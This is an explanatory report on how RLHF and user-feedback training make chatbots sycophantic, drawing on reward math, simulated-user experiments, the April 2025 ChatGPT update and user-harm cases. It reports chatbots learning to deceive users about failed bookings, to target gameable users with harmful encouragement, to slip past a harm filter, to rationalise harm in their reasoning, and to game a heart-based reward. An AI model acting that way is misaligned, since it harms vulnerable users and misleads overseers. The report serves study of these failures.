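Under the most common method of fitting a reward model, an advantage of 0.5 means that about 62 per cent of raters preferred the agreeable answer. The model also agrees about 62 per cent of the time when β = 1, but it agrees almost always when β = 0.1, even though 38 per cent of raters preferred the correction. Even a preference of 56 to 44, which is an advantage of 0.24, makes the model agree about 92 per cent of the time when β = 0.1.

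The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed 1 per cent of the time that bats are blind, training with an advantage of 0.5 and β = 0.1 would raise that to 60 per cent. If it agreed once in ten thousand times, the same training would raise that to only about 1.5 per cent. These figures are for an ideal solution, which real training only approximates, and real answers differ in many ways besides agreement.

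*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, uses this rule to work out when training makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They average exp(reward/β) over the answers that agree with the user, and separately over the answers that correct her. Agreement becomes more common if the first average is larger. The exponential gives far more weight to the few answers with the highest rewards, so this test can give a different result from comparing average rewards.

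For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct her. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90 per cent score 0.5 and the other 10 per cent, which are more charming, score 2. The average agreeing answer scores 0.65, which is less than a correction, and training with β = 1 reduces agreement from 50 to 45 per cent. With β = 0.1, agreement rises above 99.9 per cent, because almost all the model's answers are now charming ones. A developer who looked only at average scores, or who tested a lightly trained version, would expect agreement to fall.

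The three researchers also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took many questions in which a user suggested something false, generated 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. The overall effect therefore depends on which questions people ask, which may explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

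They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. For the user who thinks bats are blind, a penalty of 0.5 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreeing. They prove that a penalty of the right size keeps agreement from rising above its original level while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model this way. The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement with a falsehood, even when the user only hints at her belief, and training could teach the model to exploit that program's mistakes.

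### When more training makes answers worse

A reward model can add to the errors in raters' preferences because it copies those preferences imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a model is trained heavily against such a copy. Collecting human judgements would have been slow, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained against a proxy reward model and tracked the gold score during training.

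The gold score rose as the model moved away from the original, then fell, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes. Overoptimisation is the stage at which raising the proxy reward further lowers the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve from this earlier work as

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the drift, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the true score starts at 0, peaks at 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7, and returns to 0 when *d* is about 7.4. Beyond that, training has made the model worse than the original. Whatever the constants, the model has lost all its gains when *d* reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

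The curve resembles the one for the woman whose app counted only her minutes of video, and Gao and colleagues noted the similarity to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality.

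As with the video app, a developer who watches only the proxy cannot see where the peak is. The curve also shows only overall answer quality, so a company cannot use it to work out how much of any decline is due to flattery.

### Training on simulated users

Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, while a user who clicks thumbs up is judging an answer to her own question, about her plans and beliefs. The 2026 amplification analysis conjectures that this makes users' ratings favour agreement even more than annotators' ratings do, because a user may believe the mistake in her question. Companies still have reasons to use these ratings, because they cost nothing to collect and reflect what customers like.

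Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model can learn from them. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who worked on this study, had earlier simulated recommenders that shift their users' tastes. This time, the researchers used language models to play the users of a chatbot in four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
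|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A request for a flight, room, table or ticket, which the booking tool fails to process | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

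Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. A second copy of the same model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating because the researchers found the smaller model unrealistic.

To imitate thumbs up and thumbs down, the researchers kept only the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations, which counted as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth, which counted as thumbs down. They trained the model on these, had the new model hold another round of conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

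The original chatbot behaved well in almost every situation, so the researchers were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Chance variation between replies was enough to start it. One reply to a gambler might be slightly more indulgent than the others and earn a slightly better rating. Training makes such replies more common, and in the next round the most indulgent replies are more indulgent than before. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit said she was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

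In the booking setting, users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted that the booking had failed. They could not see the error, so the chatbot got better ratings by saying that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or raised doubts about the trip, such as by mentioning the weather in New York. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the larger version with 27 billion weights.

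### Two gullible users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful replies. That is plausible for bookings, since users can't see that the tool failed, but many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth than approval of their drinking. So the researchers divided the therapy users into a majority who rated good advice highly and a minority, whom they called gameable, who gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behavior. Each conversation came with notes from the user's earlier sessions, which for a gameable user might mention that he relied too much on the chatbot's guidance.

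When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm with them and give everyone else good advice, because treating the two groups differently brought more reward. Suppose a gameable user gives 9 points for encouragement and 3 for good advice, while any other user gives 2 for encouragement and 8 for good advice. With two gameable users in a hundred, a chatbot that always gives good advice earns 98 × 8 + 2 × 3 = 790 points. One that encourages everybody earns 98 × 2 + 2 × 9 = 214. One that tells the two groups apart earns 98 × 8 + 2 × 9 = 802, the highest possible score.

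The notes might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target those who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target users whose notes called them gullible, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with gullible people. In another version, conversations with both groups opened identically, and the chatbot had to work out which kind of user it was talking to as the conversation went on. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

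### Tests that missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a standard test for toxic language. The scores often did not change, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained on a group of users of whom 2 per cent were gameable showed no difference from the original model.

The sycophancy tests consist of quiz questions and requests for comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions. They don't trigger the bad behaviour because they contain no troubled users and no notes about someone's character. The chatbots could also behave badly outside the setting where they had trained, since one trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings.

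A language model reading the chatbot's conversations could recognise open encouragement of drug use or theft, but often missed subtle steering. To find either, it had to read conversations like those used to train the chatbot. Only the company has those, so an outside tester with a general set of questions might find nothing wrong.

The researchers also asked the therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. In one case, the user was a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was struggling to stay awake at work. The chatbot reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job, then told him to take a small dose. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a supervisor who skimmed its reasoning for bad intentions would usually have found none. It did this although its training had not included any written reasoning.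 However, written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt that repeatedly pressed the chatbot for its motives.

### Two remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much. But it improved the chatbots' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

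The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter the conversations before each round of training, removing those it judged harmful, however highly the user had rated them. They tried guiding its judgements with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

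In the booking setting, the researchers told the filter that users could not see that the tool had failed and that hiding the error was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

This is close to what Cotra had feared in 2021, when she wrote that a model marked down for deception might learn to hide its deception. The filter removed one way of earning good ratings, and training strengthened another that the filter let through. There was no sign that the chatbot was trying to escape detection, but the result is the same for the person trying to book a flight.

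### What simulated users can and cannot show

The researchers instructed a language model to play the gameable users, who reward encouragement, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do so or how often they would bother to click. In most settings, the chatbot was also learning to get approval from a copy of its own starting model, which may have been easier than getting it from a person. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details were unrealistic. The booking tool kept failing, and users who took a risk in the advice setting always had a good experience. The researchers wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, and did not try to estimate how common it would be.

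The experiments did show that if a few users reward harmful replies, and something in the conversation identifies those users, a model can learn through ordinary training to give them harmful replies without anyone intending it. The 2 per cent result shows that a small minority of such users is enough, which weakens the reasonable objection that most people don't want a therapist to praise their drinking.

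Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real people, which would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to defend ethically. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF trained models to mislead real people into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators are probably harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answers.

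Williams and colleagues also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's app. They thought Chai's training for engagement could have led the chatbot to write what it did, but they had no access to the company's records. Few companies publish how they train their chatbots, so other platforms may also have trained on user feedback without any known case of such harm. Evidence from a much larger group of real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used to train ChatGPT.

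## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with a new version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within five days. On 2 May, OpenAI published its own account of what had happened inside the company. In November, The New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The two accounts mostly agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly staff had recognised the fault before the release.

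### How version HH won

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve the model's science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and tried them on some of its users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

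Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's own account of its A/B tests refers only to "usage patterns".

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave HH a vibe check. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

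OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a test result. The difference matters for controllability because, if the testers had named the problem, OpenAI released HH despite having detected it.

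Managers had good test scores and happy users on one side and the testers' unease on the other. They decided to launch.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI listed better problem-solving, changes to when the model saved memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but did not mention that it had changed the training reward.

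Users began posting examples almost at once. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more worrying reports. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another reported that after an hour of conversation ChatGPT insisted he was a messenger from God. Single examples are weak evidence, because a screenshot can leave out what the user typed earlier. But OpenAI confirmed the general pattern, writing that after the update ChatGPT had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

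On Sunday 27 April, Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*). Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new versions, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison. The new version replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

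The system prompt looked like the cause for only a few hours. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". That would have meant the fault lay in a badly written instruction and had little to do with training. But OpenAI later said that the phrase about the user's vibe was not to blame, as Willison noted in an update, and other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap because, as former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin explained in a quote published by The Decoder (2025), a company can't simply use a prompt to switch off sycophancy that training has built into a model's weights.

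On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which staff called GG. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable, and every user had GG again by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

### The causes OpenAI gave

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on the Tuesday, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into a single model. The April update included changes to memory, the freshness of its data and its use of user feedback, among others. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its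 primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI called this its "early assessment", writing that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Developers can test such an explanation directly with an ablation, retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the fault disappears. OpenAI published no ablations with its account. Georgetown Law found in July that the company had released only high-level summaries and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify its fixes.

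Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer finding. On the Monday of the rollback, the teams that worked on ChatGPT met to review what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The article does not describe how they established this.

It is also unclear whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training was new. In its statement on the Tuesday, OpenAI described the ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, but three days later it described them as an addition made in this update. The company may have used them before in some less direct way, such as choosing training examples, but it has not explained why its two accounts differ.

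Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thought the company had probably trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a thumbs up. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, but a thumbs up applies to a single answer, so this one would have needed a different design. Lambert suspected that it was too easy to over-optimise, because reinforcement learning with several rewards raises whichever is easiest to raise. He also quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens with thumbs ratings.

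### How a change of weight can reverse an answer

A small example shows how a new signal could overturn an old one. A man who is buying a house tells a chatbot that he plans to skip the survey because the place feels solid. The chatbot can agree with him or advise him to pay for the survey, and before training it is equally likely to do either. The primary signal scores the agreeable answer 0.4 lower than the frank one, while the signal from user feedback scores it 0.6 higher. If *w* is the weight on the primary signal and 1 − *w* the weight on user feedback, the agreeable answer's total advantage is

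*w* × (−0.4) + (1 − *w*) × 0.6 = 0.6 − *w*

Under the reward rule for RLHF, with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp((0.6 − *w*)/0.1).

| Weight on the primary signal (*w*) | Advantage of agreeing | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 73% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 88% |

When the weight falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a model that usually recommended the survey will usually tell the man to skip it. The primary signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin, but the sum changes sign at a weight of 0.6. With β = 1, the same change of weight would raise agreement only from 48 to 52 per cent.

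A company can cross this threshold without deliberately reducing the weight of the primary signal. If the primary signal keeps a weight of 1 and developers add user feedback with a weight of *v*, the advantage of agreeing is −0.4 + 0.6*v*, which is positive when *v* is greater than two thirds.

The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless in separate tests can do harm together. If agreeing has an advantage of −0.25, a model agrees 8 per cent of the time. A change that adds 0.1 to that advantage raises agreement to 18 per cent. A developer who tested three such changes separately and added up the increases would expect agreement of about 40 per cent, but the three together raise it to 62 per cent. OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, so these numbers can only illustrate its explanation.

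### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI has not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI, and do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The researchers compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

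| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful as the weight rose. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight said goodbye to a user several times in a row while he typed gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they saw no obvious case of it at the moderate weight.

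The experiment supports part of OpenAI's explanation. With everything else held fixed, putting more weight on users' reactions made the model produce more of what users had reacted to and made it less helpful. But Han and colleagues measured tone and did not test whether the model agreed with false beliefs. The result also illustrates that approval and engagement are different proxies, since a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is unlikely to prolong a conversation.

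*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper from Meta, reports that people usually click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and that this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy issue. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, so the reward model favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The researchers decided that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

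### Selected in training, then selected for release

OpenAI's training and its later A/B test both favoured answers that users liked. Choosing among finished versions can increase flattery even though it doesn't change any version's weights. For example, accidental differences in training might leave a company with five versions that flatter users in 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 per cent of their answers. If users enjoy flattery and the versions are otherwise alike, the company will release the last one, which flatters 10 percentage points more often than the average candidate.

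Choosing among more candidates makes an extreme winner more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes the same effect when a program picks the best of several answers. The population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied selected among finished programs in a similar way.

An A/B test is also a poor check on training if both rely on the same kind of approval. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta's model and found that the average predicted score for hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts during A/B tests. Once a company has trained on predicted hearts, a successful A/B test mostly confirms that the prediction was accurate. Whether users come back is not fully independent of their approval either. Among new users of Meta AI, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of thumbs up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds of still being active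 in the second week. The correlation is modest and does not show that pleasing answers caused people to return.

Before HH, OpenAI had chosen at least one earlier version of GPT-4o partly for its popularity. In its August 2024 release notes, the company announced an update that "ChatGPT users tend to prefer", but admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed. The Wall Street Journal later reported that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Flattery could increase from one update to the next in this way, particularly since existing models write some of the example answers used to train new versions. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to measure whether this happened.

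Both accounts describe the release decision, so the evidence that approval guided it is stronger than the evidence about the training reward. But neither account reports how sycophantic the losing versions were. If all the finalists were equally sycophantic, HH won the A/B test for some other quality, and its sycophancy came entirely from training.

### Why each test missed the fault

OpenAI had no automated test for sycophancy in its release process. A version could praise every user's plan without scoring lower on tests of maths, coding or general usefulness. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not used this research in deciding whether to launch. Some AI experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they were astounded by the lack of a sycophancy test, since Anthropic had built one in 2022.

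The safety tests were mostly for direct harm by malicious users. A man who wants encouragement for a café is not malicious, and the praise he gets is not dangerous in the way that instructions for a weapon are. OpenAI had some tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them mainly to track progress and did not let them block a launch. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and it had expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

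The A/B test did involve ordinary conversations, but it measured whether people liked the answers and relied on totals across many users. Lambert wondered whether HH might have been a far better assistant for most tasks and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If 95 of every 100 conversations improve by one point each and the other five get worse by ten, the total still rises by 45 points. A company that saw only this total would launch the update, even if every user had rated the answers honestly.

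It is still puzzling that people in the A/B test liked HH when so many others complained within two days. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Another possible reason is that flattery is pleasant at first but becomes annoying with repetition, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People who saw screenshots online could also discover that ChatGPT was flattering other users too, while people in the test saw only the praise they received themselves.

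The expert testers came closest to catching the fault, but they had only an impression, and OpenAI reviewed personality less formally than safety. Lambert points out that researchers are trained to improve measurable scores and find it hard to overrule them on instinct. He also notes that new models often feel slightly strange, and that testers can struggle to say what is wrong. A company that stopped a launch whenever a model felt strange would release very little. But OpenAI could have written a few dozen prompts containing bad plans and compared HH's replies with GG's before deciding whether to launch.

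### The return to GG

OpenAI had released GG, the version to which it returned, on 27 March. In its release notes, OpenAI called GG more intuitive, creative and collaborative. Willison recorded that day that it had already reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors vote between the answers of two models. GG was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG as well as HH.

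OpenAI's explanation for HH therefore does not fully explain ChatGPT's sycophancy. If the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in HH, then GG had become too flattering without it. The primary signal may have been limiting sycophancy, as the company believed, but it was already failing to do so adequately in March. The preference data that the Wall Street Journal described might explain GG's flattery, although the newspaper's report does not connect the data with GG specifically.

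According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back to a version before GG because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A model's personality and skills come from the same set of weights, so a company cannot combine an earlier version's personality with a later version's skills without further training. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but it had no equally quick way to remove the sycophancy that remained in GG, which went back to serving hundreds of millions of people.

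### Where the intention was lost

The Model Spec already instructed the model not to be sycophantic and, in a passage quoted by Georgetown Law, to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". So the intention was not lost in the written instructions, the first of the five places where that can happen.

There is firm evidence of failures in both measurement and the decision to release. OpenAI admits that it had no release test for a behaviour its own rules forbade. It also says that it launched HH because of positive signals from users, despite the testers' doubts, and that this was the wrong call.

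Reward misspecification is probable but less certain. OpenAI's explanation, the war room's conclusion and Meta's experiment all support it, but the first two come from inside OpenAI, and Meta's experiment used a different model and a different signal.

It is unknown whether goal misgeneralisation also played a part. OpenAI could investigate by running the coffee-van test on some of HH's most flattering answers, using the full reward from training. Repeating the test with the weights used for GG would show how much difference the new signal made.

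OpenAI has not released these scores. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could include the A/B results for the versions that lost to HH.

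## What happened to users: cases, numbers and experiments, 2025 to 2026

Some of the best-known cases of harm began before the ChatGPT update of April 2025, so that update cannot explain them all. A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote to one person, and a company can estimate how many of its users seem unwell. An experiment can show how a flattering answer changes people's judgement over a few minutes. It is much harder to show from any of this evidence that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide.

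### Three cases

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he lived in a false universe and could escape it only by unplugging his mind from reality. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived. After long conversations with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues summarise both cases from press reports in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). They note that, according to the transcripts, both men eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

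The transcripts are good evidence of what each side wrote, but they give little information about how the men were sleeping, what else was happening in their lives, or whether they would have become ill without a chatbot.

Adam Raine's case is harder to assess because the public cannot read his conversations. He was 16, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and given him instructions. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter by Orlins, a public defender who sides with the family, describes further allegations. According to the complaint, Adam wanted to leave a sign so that his family would find it and stop him, but ChatGPT advised him not to. The complaint also alleges that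 OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI's software detected the danger, but no effective intervention followed.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company blamed his improper use of the product, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts going back to age 11 and that people close to him had ignored his cries for help. It accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court fuller logs, which are under seal.

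The two sides also give numbers that seem to conflict but may both be true. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. A message offering a helpline may mention suicide, so we can't tell from the complaint's count how many mentions were harmful. But if ChatGPT wrote a message that encouraged him, 100 referrals don't make up for it.

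Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released version HH, so whatever part ChatGPT played, he was talking to an earlier model. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the weaknesses it was working on.

Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by the time they wrote. They also cite press reports linking such spirals to at least 14 deaths. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over three months, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His case is so far known only from their account. *Another Week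 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints against the company in one week of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general.

### What nineteen sets of chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the complete logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

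Most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though the paper gives the share as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas. One told a user that his insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. In 21 per cent, the chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings. About 15 per cent of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking.

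Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, which two researchers confirmed by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10 per cent. When users wrote about violence towards others, in 82 messages, the chatbot discouraged it in only 17 per cent of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17 and 33 per cent, for how often the chatbot encouraged the violence. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

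Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, but the correlation would appear even if romance had no effect, because a lonely person absorbed in a chatbot is likely both to write love messages and to stay for hours.

These logs also cannot show how common such conversations are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion. Logs from 19 contented users might have contained plenty of flattery too. But the chatbots in these logs did endorse strange ideas and make them grander, which rules out the explanation that the users supplied all the ideas and the chatbots merely tolerated them.

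### How many people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. Altman had said that month that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, which gives these numbers:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
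| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added together, because one person may appear in all three. OpenAI also warned that its detection system wrongly flags some people, and such errors matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose 500 users in every million are in a psychotic or manic emergency. A system that catches 80 per cent of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 300 people. The system then flags about 700 in a million, or 0.07 per cent, but about three in seven of them are not in an emergency, and it misses 100 people who are.

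Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. If 7 in every 10,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, with or without a chatbot, then ChatGPT would have 560,000 such users without having harmed any of them. If the normal rate is 6 in 10,000 and the chatbot adds one more, the total is still 560,000, but the chatbot made 80,000 of those people ill. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the rate among similar people who do not use chatbots, or records of who was ill before they started using one. People who are becoming manic might also write to a chatbot more than before, which would raise the figure even if the chatbot made none of them ill.

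*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analysed real conversations and came closer to measuring the harm itself. It found severe potential for a chatbot to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and signs that this had actually happened in 0.048 per cent. In another 0.018 per cent, it found signs that the chatbot had distorted what the user did. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.048 per cent is 48,000 a day. OpenAI's 0.07 per cent is a share of people rather than conversations, so its similarity to 0.076 per cent is a coincidence. The analysis depends on what users write, so it would not count someone who acts on a false belief and never mentions it again.

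### Four weeks with ChatGPT

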